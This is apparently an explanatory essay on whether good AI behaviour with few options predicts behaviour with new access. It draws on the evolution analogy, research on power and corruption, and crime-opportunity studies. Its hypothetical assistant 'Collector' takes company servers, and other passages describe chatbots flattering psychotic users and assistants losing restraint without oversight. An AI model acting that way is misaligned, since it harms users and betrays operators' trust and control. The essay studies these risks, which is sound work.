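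The pill itself is a clearer example. The United States approved it in 1960, and within five years millions of American women who grew up without it had taken it. But many couples had already been trying to avoid pregnancy in other ways, so an observer could have predicted much of the demand from their earlier choices.

It is also unclear how far modern behaviour departs from fitness. Parents who have fewer children and invest more in each may end up with more surviving descendants when resources are scarce. Many kings and nobles planned carefully for the future of their bloodlines, so leaving descendants can be a human motive. Evolutionary explanations for a habit are also easy to invent after the fact and hard to test. None of this affects the narrower point that people can satisfy a taste for sweetness without getting the energy that made the taste useful, as they do with diet drinks.

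### From natural selection to training

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has five steps.

1. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. It gave them drives such as hunger, lust and parental love, without giving them fitness itself as a goal.
2. With the options early humans had, following these drives usually increased their fitness.
3. When people invented new options, the drives and fitness came apart.
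4. AI training also adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well, and many different drives could produce that behaviour.
5. A system's drives may therefore match its developers' wishes only on the options it had in training, and come apart from them when it can find or invent others.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this argument, gives parental love as an example of the third step. Parental love became less closely linked to fitness as industrial society gave people more ways to put their loved ones' well-being first.

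Soares compares two theories that an observer of early humans might have held. The first is that humans care about reproduction itself and will queue to use sperm banks once they have invented them. The second is that humans care about other things and will invent birth control. Both theories predict that smarter humans will have more children until those inventions arrive, so the observer cannot tell from the evidence which is right. The supervisor who watched Worker and Collector complete a thousand tasks had the same problem.

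We can only tell the theories apart in cases where they make different predictions, and Soares thinks that current AI systems already provide some. Chatbots have encouraged the delusions of users who showed signs of psychosis, although the same models recommend sleep when asked what such a user needs. Soares suggests that the training data may have been ambiguous. Developers reward responses that people rate highly, and if none of the raters was prone to psychosis, their ratings might have favoured flattery and real help equally. When a vulnerable person uses the system, the flattering response is no longer the helpful one.

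The five steps show only that an AI system's drives may lead it somewhere its developers don't want. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further and conclude that a mature AI's preferences would almost certainly conflict with ours, however its developers had trained it. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls this inference barely justified, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) adds that the argument is unfalsifiable.

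### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

Early humans could have mixed honey with animal fat to make a food with more sugar and fat than ice cream. Honey is about 82 per cent sugar, so a mixture of equal parts is 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat, more than twice as much of each as ice cream contains. Yudkowsky used to say, mistakenly, that nothing in our ancestors' environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream.

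The book uses this mixture to make a different point, about prediction. Aliens who knew that evolution had given people a taste for sugar, fat and salt might predict that we would love bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but they would not think of ice cream. Similarly, developers might know exactly what they had rewarded in training and still fail to predict what their AI would choose.

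Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) describes a test of whether the aliens would have been wrong. The blogger bought a jar of rendered bear fat and served it with honey and salt to about ten people at a gathering of writers. Six of them rated the snack out of ten, and also rated ice cream from memory.

| Taster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
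| Bear fat, honey and salt | 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Ice cream | 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 8.5 |

Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one liked them equally. The tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat, knew about the argument and may have enjoyed the novelty, so their scores are weak evidence of most people's tastes. Still, the scores suggest the aliens' prediction was less foolish than it sounds.

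Signore Galilei thinks the argument still has some force, because supermarkets sell ice cream and not bear fat with honey. But that may be because bears are much harder to farm than cows. Aliens who had noticed this might have predicted a food made with cream and plant sugar, though probably not that people would like it frozen.

A commenter on the tasting argued that if people do prefer the bear fat and eat ice cream only because it is easier to produce, the aliens' prediction is wrong for now but would come true once people were rich enough to ignore the cost. Yudkowsky and Soares need the opposite pattern, in which an agent looks predictable while it has few options and behaves unexpectedly when it has many. The commenter still expected their main argument to hold, because people who could design any food and alter their own taste buds would probably choose something much stranger than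 either dish.

A prediction only needs to be precise enough for its purpose. The aliens could have warned that people would overeat sweet and fatty food, even though they could not have named the flavours in an ice cream parlour. Similarly, a supervisor who knew that Collector valued computing resources could see the danger in connecting it to the servers without predicting what it would do with them.

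### What evolution shaped and what training shapes

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to an earlier version of the analogy on the grounds that evolution shaped what people learn much less directly than training shapes an AI system. Genes set up a person's learning process, and experience then shapes the connections in the brain, so evolution, which acted on the genes, had very little direct influence on what each person learned. In an AI system, the training code sets up the learning process, and training directly shapes the weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the system.

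Early and modern humans are different learners who grew up with different experiences, whereas an AI system that receives a new tool after training is the same learner in a new situation. Pope expects behaviour to differ more between two learners with different training than between two situations for one learner, so comparing humans across thousands of generations makes AI systems look less stable than they are.

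The women who started taking the pill in the 1960s are a better match for an AI system with a new tool, because the same people lived first without the option and then with it. Their behaviour fits Pope's expectation fairly well, since the pill let many of them act on a wish they already had and could have explained.

Pope also describes how a person comes to want ice cream. Eating it activates genetically specified reward circuits, which makes the person more inclined to seek it out again. Pope thinks the lesson for AI is to avoid rewarding systems for bad actions. This may be difficult when developers use learned reward functions they don't fully understand, and it doesn't help with options that never came up in training, such as taking the servers in Collector's case.

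Pope also objects that evolution could not make early humans care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Yudkowsky made the same observation earlier in *Thou Art Godshatter*, noting that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. A language model, by contrast, learns a great deal about honesty and helpfulness from human writing before developers train it to be an assistant. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape an AI's motives, but accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

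Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and training differ greatly, but argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, that the differences make matters worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive, and natural selection can add only a little in each generation, so the genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is useful. Making people care at least somewhat about honesty was a simpler way to make them look honest. Training adjusts billions or trillions of weights at once, so it has room for an enormous number of separate patterns of conversation and less need for such a shortcut. A model can also learn to predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it can likewise learn to predict what friendly people will say without becoming friendly.

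This is a good reason to doubt that training will reproduce human motives, but a weaker reason to expect a strange goal in their place. A system made up of many separate patterns may have no general goal that could rank new options. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, was largely a vast collection of "relatively shallow memorized policy-patterns". Such a system would resemble the assistant with only habits, for which the first premise of the argument about new options is false. They add that Llama also had some deeper structure, and that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow.

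### Whether the argument condemns all change

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book on the day it came out, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that the book's reasoning proves too much. If we can't tell from a mind's origins what it will want in new conditions, we can't tell what our own descendants will want either, because culture and natural selection will change them. Hanson divides those descendants into a small group, "us", and a much larger one, "them", which will be more powerful. We can't predict what "they" will want, so by the book's logic we should expect "them" to kill "us" and should prevent "them" from ever existing.

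Some people replied that AI might change faster than human descendants would, or that human desires are harder to reshape. Hanson is unconvinced, because culture has made people's values very pliable and can change them quickly too. Hanson also doubts that we can learn nothing about later behaviour from past training, and that people must exert all their influence on AI early. People might instead have a long period in which to respond to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like.

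An unsigned comment under the review replies with an analogy to engine design. Most arrangements of iron don't make a working engine, and random changes to a blueprint would ruin one, but a skilled engineer can change the design without breaking it. On this view, the future can keep what we value if people who value it deliberately create successors who do too. This addresses Hanson's claim that the argument condemns every change. It also makes the conclusion about AI depend on how much control developers have over what training produces, a point on which Pope disagrees with the book.

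AI systems also differ from our descendants in not having a human brain. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same book's supplement, argues that culture's effect on human values depended on the kind of brain people have. For example, people may wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe because the brain uses itself as a model of other people's brains. Our near descendants will inherit much the same brain, whereas an AI has to learn about pain from the outside. Raising an AI like a child might therefore give a very different result. This is a reason to predict AI behaviour with less confidence than our grandchildren's, though it falls well short of showing that prediction is impossible.

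### What carries over to AI training

None of these objections apply to Soares's comparison of two theories about early humans, because it doesn't depend on how genes or brains work. The human examples also show people looking for ways to satisfy their drives and building new options when they found none, which the animal experiments didn't show. But we can't use them to estimate how often AI training will leave a harmful drive behind, because humanity is a single case and a quite different process produced it.

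*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a closer comparison than natural selection for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI system's weights during training. Natural selection has no aim, but a dog breeder has one and can check each generation against it, as AI developers do. If someone had carefully bred people for friendliness over many generations, those people would probably be friendly in most familiar situations. However, a breeder can select only for behaviour she sees, so if she keeps every dog on a lead, she can't tell which ones would chase sheep.

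Carlsmith argues that an AI's motives could be quite strange and still be safe enough. An image classifier makes some mistakes that no person would make, yet it can be reliable in ordinary use. On this view, the most important thing is that a system rejects harmful options when it gets them, which it can do even if its long-term aims don't match ours exactly. A version of Collector that valued computing time but firmly refused to take anything without permission would leave the servers alone. Carlsmith also thinks that people who treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that AI is hard to align should give weight to good behaviour there too.

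A refusal of this kind would have to extend to options missing from training, and Carlsmith accepts that it might not. A system with some long-term aims might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't quite cover, much as Soares warned that an AI might get around a trained "flinch". Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such refusals could hold, but he thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on them in an AI that is smarter than people and has strange motives.

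## Whether power changes people or shows what they were already like

Giving someone power is probably the closest human equivalent to connecting an AI assistant to a company's servers. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) defines power as "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". Discretion here means the choices open to a person, so people who gain power also gain options.

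Lord Acton wrote in the nineteenth century that power tends to corrupt. Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson, has argued instead that power reveals what people were already like. The daughters in Karnofsky's King Lear problem fit either view, since they may have been cruel all along or may have become cruel once they had a kingdom.

If power only reveals what people were already like, then what they were like beforehand should predict how they use it, and their behaviour should depend on which options they have rather than how long they have had them. They should also return to their old behaviour when they lose the extra options. If power corrupts, people of every character should behave worse, and more so the longer they stay in power. Because power has changed them, they may choose differently after losing it, even among the options they had before.

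A third possibility is that people who want power are unusual to begin with. Suppose 10 per cent of people would abuse an office, and these people are twice as likely as others to seek one. They would then make up about 18 per cent of candidates. Someone comparing office-holders with the general public might conclude that holding office corrupts people, even if it had never changed anybody.

### Experiments that measured character first

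In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated task. He told half of them that they had formal powers, such as changing the workers' pay, and almost all of these students used their powers. They also had a lower opinion of their workers than the other supervisors did. We can infer little about corruption from their use of the powers, because the other supervisors had none to use. The lower opinion is better evidence of a change, because supervisors in either group could have formed one. In a later pilot study based on Kipnis's experiment, however, participants rarely used their powers.

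Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh reported in 2001 that the effect of power depends on the person. They distinguished people with a communal orientation, who pay attention to what others need, from people with an exchange orientation, who keep track of what others owe them. In one experiment, participants sat in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair, then divided tasks between themselves and another person. Communal people tended to take on more of the work when they sat in the professor's chair, while exchange-oriented people tended to take on less.

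*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar pattern for moral identity, or how much being moral matters to a person's sense of self. Feeling powerful was associated with more self-interested behaviour in people with a weak moral identity, but less in people with a strong one.

These two results favour the view that power reveals what people were already like, because a measure of character predicted the direction of power's effect on them. But the effect may also depend on passing thoughts. Lamprinakos, Stavraki and colleagues (2024) found that power could increase or reduce cheating, depending on which thoughts it made people more confident in. The demands of the role matter too. In *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, Overbeck and Park (2001) assigned people to powerful or powerless roles in an email exchange. In two experiments, the powerful were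 better at telling the powerless apart as individuals. In a third, a task that focused them on the organisation's needs could weaken this advantage.

### A game with real money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave people real control over other people's money, which confers more power than sitting in a professor's chair does. In their first experiment, they randomly divided 478 Swiss business students into leaders and followers. Each of the 162 leaders made one decision about how to share points, which the researchers converted into cash. The followers sat in the same room and had no say.

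Each leader had either one follower or three. A leader could keep the default split, give up 10 points so that a follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the followers lost a total of 60. Some leaders could also choose to gain 150 points while the followers lost 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that hurt the group.

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
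| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The researchers conclude that power corrupts. In their model, a leader's satisfaction is

U = L + l × x − c(p) × max(x − n, 0),

where L is the leader's starting pay, x is how far the leader goes in taking from the followers, and l is the gain from each further step. The limit that social norms allow is n, and c(p) is the guilt for each step beyond it, which falls as the leader's power p rises. If each step costs more in guilt than it brings in, the leader stops at the limit, however large the largest available gain. On this model, a leader who turns down 50 points but accepts 150 on the same terms must have become less sensitive to guilt.

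However, the same choices could come from a leader who has not changed. Suppose breaking the norm feels as bad as losing 80 points, whatever the amount taken. Taking 50 points is then worth 50 − 80 = −30, so the leader declines, but taking 150 is worth 150 − 80 = 70, so the leader accepts. Extra followers may have a similar effect. One follower loses all 60 points, whereas three lose 20 each, and some leaders may mind a large loss to one person more than small losses to several. Like Collector, such leaders would have behaved well earlier only because they had no option they preferred.

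The second experiment followed 168 leaders over 15 decisions. Beforehand, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the option that hurt the group, and the researchers announced this to everyone. Each leader began with one follower and three options. After five decisions, 72 randomly chosen leaders each gained two more followers, and after ten they also gained the fourth option. The next table shows the estimated chance that a leader hurt the group in all five decisions of a stage.

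| | Decisions 1–5 | Decisions 6–10 | Decisions 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who gained power | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Leaders who did not | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Many leaders broke a rule they had just endorsed. Of the leaders who had said that a responsible leader should not hurt the group, 47 per cent of those with little power kept to this throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power. Time in charge had no visible effect by itself, since leaders whose power stayed the same behaved much as before. The researchers never took the extra power away, so we don't know whether the leaders who gained it would have gone back to their earlier behaviour.

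The leaders had also completed a personality test several weeks earlier. Those who scored higher for honesty behaved better at the start, but this did not protect them from getting worse as they gained power. That is a problem for the view that power reveals what people were already like, because honesty is an obvious trait to look for in a future leader. Testosterone was a better predictor than honesty, as the effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. This finding needs confirmation because it comes from a fairly small sample and a model with many other variables. If it is right, some people are more easily corrupted than others, and a test could identify them before they have any power.

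### Keltner's theory and the evidence for it

Dacher Keltner and his colleagues proposed the most influential explanation of these effects in 2003. According to their approach-inhibition theory, powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel better, think more automatically and act more freely. People without power pay more attention to threats, feel worse, think more carefully and hold back. Galinsky and colleagues wrote in *From power to action* (2003) that the experience of power has "metamorphic effects".

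Disinhibition may partly fit both views of power. Losing an inhibition is a change, but what someone does without it may depend on desires they already had.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey, is the largest test of the theory so far. It combined results from 813 samples and 269,534 people, and supported the theory overall. Power was more strongly related to approaching rewards than to ignoring threats, and it influenced behaviour mainly through people's feelings. In the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey says that power, like caffeine, "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". Powerful people were more likely to help others, but also to be aggressive and take risks.

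Those averages alone don't show that power magnifies character. Kind people may have become more helpful and cruel people more aggressive, or power may have made the same people both more helpful and more aggressive. To tell which happened, researchers have to measure character before giving anyone power, as Bendahan and colleagues did.

Other reviews found less consistent effects. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour, whereas status, or the respect a person receives, was associated with less. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, reviewed 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that making people feel powerful for a short time had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, reviewed 154 studies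 and found that actual power made people feel powerful, which reduced their inhibitions, but also had a direct effect that increased them. The direct effect may occur because real power usually comes with responsibilities.

Much of this research relies on priming, in which people recall a time when they had power or see words and objects associated with it. Bendahan and colleagues point out that participants may guess what the experimenter expects, and that remembering power is not the same as having it. Some results have failed to replicate. In 2012, Burgmer and Englich reported that feeling powerful improved people's performance at golf and darts. In later experiments with 603 people, the average effect on motor skill was only 0.09 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero.

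Other research on priming has had similar problems. John Bargh, who worked on the experiment with the professor's chair, is best known for reporting that words associated with old age made people walk more slowly. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), large independent studies failed to reproduce such effects, and the field's leading researchers have mostly stopped working on them. This is a good reason to give more weight to studies in which people had real power, though it doesn't refute the chair experiment.

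### Close elections and lotteries

Very close elections come near to assigning political office at random, because the winner and the runner-up are likely to be similar. In *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), Fisman, Schulz and Vig used the financial disclosures that Indian law requires of candidates to compare winners with runners-up in state elections. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 per cent a year faster, and the difference held in close elections. It was larger in more corrupt states and among ministers.

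Winning office made these politicians richer, but it need not have changed their character. The runners-up may have been just as willing to take bribes, but had no official favors to sell. Similarly, if a company connected a random half of its many copies of Collector to its servers, the connected copies would take far more computing time than the others, even though the connection had not changed their preferences. Random assignment rules out self-selection as the cause of a difference, but it can't by itself show whether power changed those who received it or revealed what they were already like.

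The Indian data also contain a pattern that looks like gradual corruption. In a draft of the study, winning brought no financial benefit to politicians who had not recently held office, whereas incumbents' assets grew more than 12 per cent a year faster than those of comparable losers. But incumbents may simply know more ways to profit from office. The study could also measure wealth only for politicians who ran again, and those who had profited from office had more reason to run.

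In Brazil, how much wealth mayors gained from office depended heavily on where they governed. *The Private Gains from Political Office* (Bastos, 2025) covers more than 10,000 mayoral elections between 2008 and 2024. On average, the wealth of mayors and runners-up grew at about the same rate, 11 to 12 per cent a year. But mayors' wealth grew 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year faster than runners-up's in municipalities with weak institutions, and 6 to 8 points faster in places without a local radio news station. Where oversight was stronger, mayors did no better than runners-up, or did worse.

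Mayors of municipalities with and without a radio station had similar ages, education and other recorded characteristics, so differences in who won are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The mayors may have had similar latent preferences about public money but different chances of taking it without getting caught. The municipalities also differ in other ways, and because candidates report their own wealth, the figures may miss money that mayors hid.

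Self-selection also seems to matter. *Financial disclosure and political selection* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2019) reports that incumbents became 13 percentage points more likely to leave politics after India began to require candidates to disclose their finances. Those who stayed became more likely to win. Some politicians apparently wanted office only as long as they could keep their finances private.

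Every candidate in these studies had chosen to seek office, so the results may not apply to people who would never run. Lotteries can give power to such people. In 1718, the University of Basel began choosing professors partly by lot, to stop powerful families from controlling appointments. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tried a similar method in a laboratory. They chose 144 group leaders in equal numbers by competition, by lottery, and by a combination of the two, then let them divide money much as Bendahan's leaders had.

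How leaders were chosen made no significant difference overall, but it seemed to affect those who had overestimated their own performance. Of these, 11 of 28 took money at the group's expense after winning a competition, compared with 6 of 17 after a lottery and 3 of 25 after the combined method. The researchers suggest that winning confirms overconfident people's belief that they are exceptional. Leaders who had underestimated themselves showed the opposite pattern, with an estimated 55 per cent taking money after the combined method and 15 per cent after a competition. The groups were small, so neither pattern is certain, but how people gain power may affect what they do with it.

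### Which of these effects an AI system could have

The distinction matters for AI because it determines what a developer could find by inspecting a system before giving it new access. If the access only reveals what the system already prefers, the developer could in principle discover that preference beforehand, though not from the system's past choices alone. If the access changes what the system prefers, the new preference doesn't exist yet, and the developer could find at most a tendency to change, which the testosterone test may have detected in people.

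Giving a language model a new tool doesn't change its weights, so in this narrow sense access can only reveal what the model was already like. But a model may respond differently when it is told that it is in charge. Developers can look for this effect in a way that psychologists can't, by running identical copies of a model with and without the extra power, then taking the power away to see whether any difference remains.

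Further training could change the model itself. Suppose a company lets an assistant manage its servers and rewards it for finishing jobs quickly. The assistant sometimes takes capacity from another team without asking. Its jobs then finish sooner, so training makes it more likely to do it again. A person can form a bad habit in office in a similar way.

Habits could also form without training, though less permanently. During a long task, a model can read what it did earlier and treat it as a precedent. Flattery could work the same way. Powerful people often hear more praise than criticism, and an AI system that directs other systems might read hundreds of messages agreeing with it. Deleting the record should remove both effects, unless the system has saved something from it to lasting memory.

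Disinhibition is harder to compare between people and AI systems, because in people it seems to work largely through feelings, and it is unclear whether AI systems have anything that plays the same role. But a system might still learn restraint only when somebody checks its work. If a new permission lets it act without approval, it could lose the cue that kept it restrained and behave more like a mayor in a town with no radio station to report misconduct.

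Developers choose which AI systems to trust with more access. In the original example, Worker and Collector were equally productive. But if Collector worked harder whenever it was offered extra computing time, a company that gave the servers to its most productive assistant would choose Collector.

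## What crime research says about judging people who had little opportunity

Most employees have never stolen from their employer, but many have never had a good chance to. If a company's gardener and accountant both have clean records, the accountant's is better evidence of honesty because she has been able to move the company's money for years. How much better depends on how far crime results from opportunity rather than character, which criminologists have debated for decades.

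### Opportunity as a cause of crime

In 1979, Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed that crimes such as theft require a likely offender to meet a suitable target with no capable guardian present. A guardian is anyone whose presence discourages the crime, such as a neighbour or a doorman. Their routine activity theory takes the supply of likely offenders as given, so it implies that crime can rise without anyone becoming less honest. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) uses the theory to explain why burglary increased in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. More women took full-time jobs, which left more homes empty during the day. Electronic goods also became easier to carry, and the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

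Ronald Clarke came to a similar view while working for the British Home Office in the early 1970s. He studied young people who ran away from training schools and found that the schools' regimes explained the running away better than the young people's personalities and backgrounds did. In 2012 he argued that even generally law-abiding people can drift into particular crimes if they regularly have easy opportunities to commit them, especially at work. If he is right, many people with clean records would have worse ones had they taken different jobs. Clarke accepts that the evidence for such claims needs strengthening.

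Clarke's view implies that blocking one crime will make many offenders stop. His critics thought that opportunity decides only when and where a determined person offends, so blocking one crime merely leads to another. Criminologists call this displacement.

### When thieves needed a helmet

West Germany's motorcycle helmet law happened to provide a good test. The law required riders of faster motorcycles to wear helmets from 1976 and was extended in 1978, but there were no fines until August 1980. After that, anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse was likely to attract attention by riding without a helmet. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, found that the law had no effect on thefts until the fines began. Some of the yearly figures, from Felson and Clarke, are below.

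| Year | Motorcycles stolen | Cars stolen | Bicycles stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153,153 | 64,131 | 358,865 |
| 1982 | 134,735 | 78,543 | 453,850 |
| 1984 | 90,008 | 72,170 | 376,946 |
| 1986 | 54,208 | 70,245 | 301,890 |

By 1986, thieves were taking about 99,000 fewer motorcycles a year, but only about 6,000 more cars. Bicycle thefts rose at first and then fell below their original level, perhaps partly because of changes in insurance and better locks. A shortage of young men probably doesn't explain the drop in motorcycle thefts, because all other theft rose by 21 per cent over the same period. Motorcycle thefts in London also fell by 24 per cent in the year after Britain introduced its helmet law.

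Many people who would have stolen a motorcycle in 1979 presumably did not steal one in 1986, because the helmet law had made it less convenient. Someone who compared their records for the two years might wrongly conclude that they had become more honest. Mayhew and colleagues expected the law to have much less effect on people who stole motorcycles to sell, since a thief who plans ahead can bring a helmet. An AI system that is good at planning may resemble these thieves more than the impulsive ones, so an obstacle that stops most people might not stop it.

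Displacement does happen when a similar crime remains easy. Britain required steering locks only on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older ones. West Germany required them on every car, and car theft fell and stayed down. But a Dutch government review of 55 studies, which Felson and Clarke summarise, found no displacement in 22 of them and only partial displacement in the other 33. According to Clarke, a later review of 102 studies found no displacement in 68. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found it uncommon.

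When crime seems to have been displaced, different people can be responsible for the new offences. The London Underground once altered its ticket machines to reject fake 50p coins, which anyone could make by wrapping a 10p coin in foil. When fake £1 coins then appeared, officials thought they had only moved the problem. But the new fakes took metalworking skills to make, turned up at different stations, and numbered fewer than 3,500 a month, compared with nearly 95,000 of the old ones at their peak. Most of the people who had used foil-wrapped coins had apparently stopped cheating the machines.

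These studies suggest that much crime comes from people who want its benefits only mildly. However, researchers can count displaced crimes only where they look for them, and a fall in crime doesn't show how many people would have taken the opportunity.

### Who responds to an opening

Per-Olof Wikström's situational action theory gives character a larger role. According to the Centre for Analytic Criminology's *Situational Action Theory*, a person who meets a temptation or provocation first perceives certain possible actions, then chooses among them. Personal morals and the norms of the setting filter which actions the person perceives. Self-control and fear of punishment matter only if the person perceives a crime as an option and stops to deliberate. So someone who sees an unattended handbag and never thinks of taking it hasn't chosen to be honest, because stealing it wasn't among the actions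 she considered.

This complicates the earlier point that an observer learns little from options an agent hasn't noticed. If someone doesn't think of theft because of her morals, that reflects her character, and it may be a more reliable form of honesty than resisting temptation. But the filter also has to work on unfamiliar forms of theft. An assistant that had never thought of taking servers because nobody had told it about them would look the same as one whose values had kept the idea from occurring to it.

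In *Young people's differential vulnerability to criminogenic exposure*, Wikström, Mann and Hardie (2018) tested the theory on a random sample of 716 young people in Peterborough, England. Each year from the ages of 13 to 17, the participants reported where they were, who was with them and whether they committed a crime during each hour of four days. They also answered questions about their morals and self-control, which the researchers combined into a score for crime propensity. An hour counted as risky if the young person spent unstructured time with friends, without adult supervision, either in a city or local centre or in an area where residents were unlikely to intervene. Of 190,508 waking hours, 125 included a crime.

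Propensity predicted crime better than any feature of the setting. Risky settings multiplied the chance of a crime by roughly the same factor at every level of propensity, but for young people with low propensity the chance was already so small that the increase was negligible. The researchers estimated that reducing everyone's propensity by one standard deviation would cut crime by 62.9 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for a one-standard-deviation reduction in exposure to risky settings.

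The second figure seems small beside the effect of helmet fines, but it reflects only an ordinary difference (one standard deviation) in how much time teenagers spend in risky places. The fines made one kind of theft much harder to get away with. The teenagers also had some choice about where they spent their time, so the estimates may not show exactly what would happen if somebody changed their surroundings.

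The results also don't show that anyone is immune to opportunity. If a risky setting raises the chance of a crime from one in a million to two in a million, parents can reasonably ignore the difference, but a company whose AI system has the same opportunity a million times a day can't, because the increase would add about one incident a day on average.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a shop hires a cashier whom the owner thinks is 90 per cent likely to be trustworthy, meaning that she would never steal from the till. Let p be the chance on any given day that an untrustworthy cashier has an opening and takes it, and assume that the owner would find out. After n days without a theft, the probability that the cashier is trustworthy is

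0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)^n).

The 0.9 in the denominator is the chance that she is trustworthy, in which case her record is certain to be clean. The other term is the chance that she is untrustworthy but has taken nothing for n days.

If an untrustworthy cashier never has an opportunity, p is 0 and (1 − p)^n is 1 for any n, so the probability that a cashier is trustworthy stays at 90 per cent however long the cashier works. If p is 0.01 and n is 100, then 0.99^100 is about 0.366, and the probability rises to 0.9/0.9366, or about 96 per cent.

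| Daily chance of a theft, if untrustworthy (p) | After 100 clean days | After 1,000 clean days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 90.9% | 96.1% |
| 0.01 | 96.1% | more than 99.99% |

The value of the record depends on roughly n × p, the number of thefts an untrustworthy cashier would have committed by now. An owner who counts only the days, n, may therefore be far too confident. If thefts can go undiscovered, p must be the daily chance of a theft that the owner discovers. For example, if an untrustworthy cashier would steal once every ten days and the owner would notice one theft in ten, p is 0.01. A thief who ignores the till while waiting for access to the safe has a p of 0, just like someone with no opportunity to steal.

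A company can pool the records of all copies of an AI model, because they share the same weights. If 1,000 copies each work for 100 days, the company has 100,000 days of evidence about one model, which would be overwhelming if p were 0.01. If p is 0, as it was for Collector before the company connected the servers, the extra copies add no evidence. The starting figure is also harder to justify for an AI system. A shop owner can base the 90 per cent on how earlier cashiers behaved with the same till, but a developer giving a new kind of system a new kind of access has no such history.

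### Small temptations and large ones

The calculation treats trustworthiness as a single trait. In the 1920s, the American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about having cheated and steal coins used in a puzzle. Felson and Clarke report that only a few children resisted every temptation and that most were dishonest some of the time. According to Clarke, whether a child was dishonest depended mostly on features of the situation, such as the risk of being found out. He adds that these were minor offences in artificial settings, so they are a weak basis for conclusions about serious crime.

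Children can still differ reliably in honesty even if their behaviour in one temptation poorly predicts their behaviour in the next. If children's behaviour in any two temptations has a correlation of only 0.2, their averages over ten temptations would have a correlation of (10 × 0.2)/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 0.71, with their averages over ten more, because the accidents of each situation tend to cancel out. An employer could therefore learn a lot from many small tests about how often someone will fiddle their expenses. But the formula assumes that the next ten temptations are of the same sort as the first ten, and an employer deciding whether to give someone the keys to a safe needs to predict their behaviour in a single, much larger temptation.

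*Civic honesty around the globe*, by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, tested the common assumption that people become less honest as the reward for dishonesty grows. The study used 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Research assistants took the wallets into banks, hotels, police stations and similar places, gave each one to an employee at the counter, said they had found it in the street, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held local currency worth $13.45.

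Employees contacted the owner for 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. The researchers tried a larger sum in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland.

| Money in the wallet | Share reported in the three countries |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Few people expected this. The researchers asked 299 members of the public to predict the results for the United States, and their average guess fell from 73 per cent for a wallet without money to 55 per cent for one with $94.15. They also asked 279 leading academic economists, who did better but still predicted a slight fall, from 69 to 66 per cent.

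Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the results, because security cameras and the presence of other people made no meaningful difference. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, more than 98 per cent of the money was still there, so employees weren't returning the wallets and keeping the cash. Concern for the owner is part of the explanation, since wallets with a key, which is useless to anyone else, had a reporting rate 9.2 percentage points higher than those without one. When the researchers surveyed people, they also found that the more money a wallet held, the more keeping it would feel like stealing. They conclude that a larger sum increases both the temptation and the discomfort of seeing oneself as a thief, and that the discomfort sometimes grows faster.

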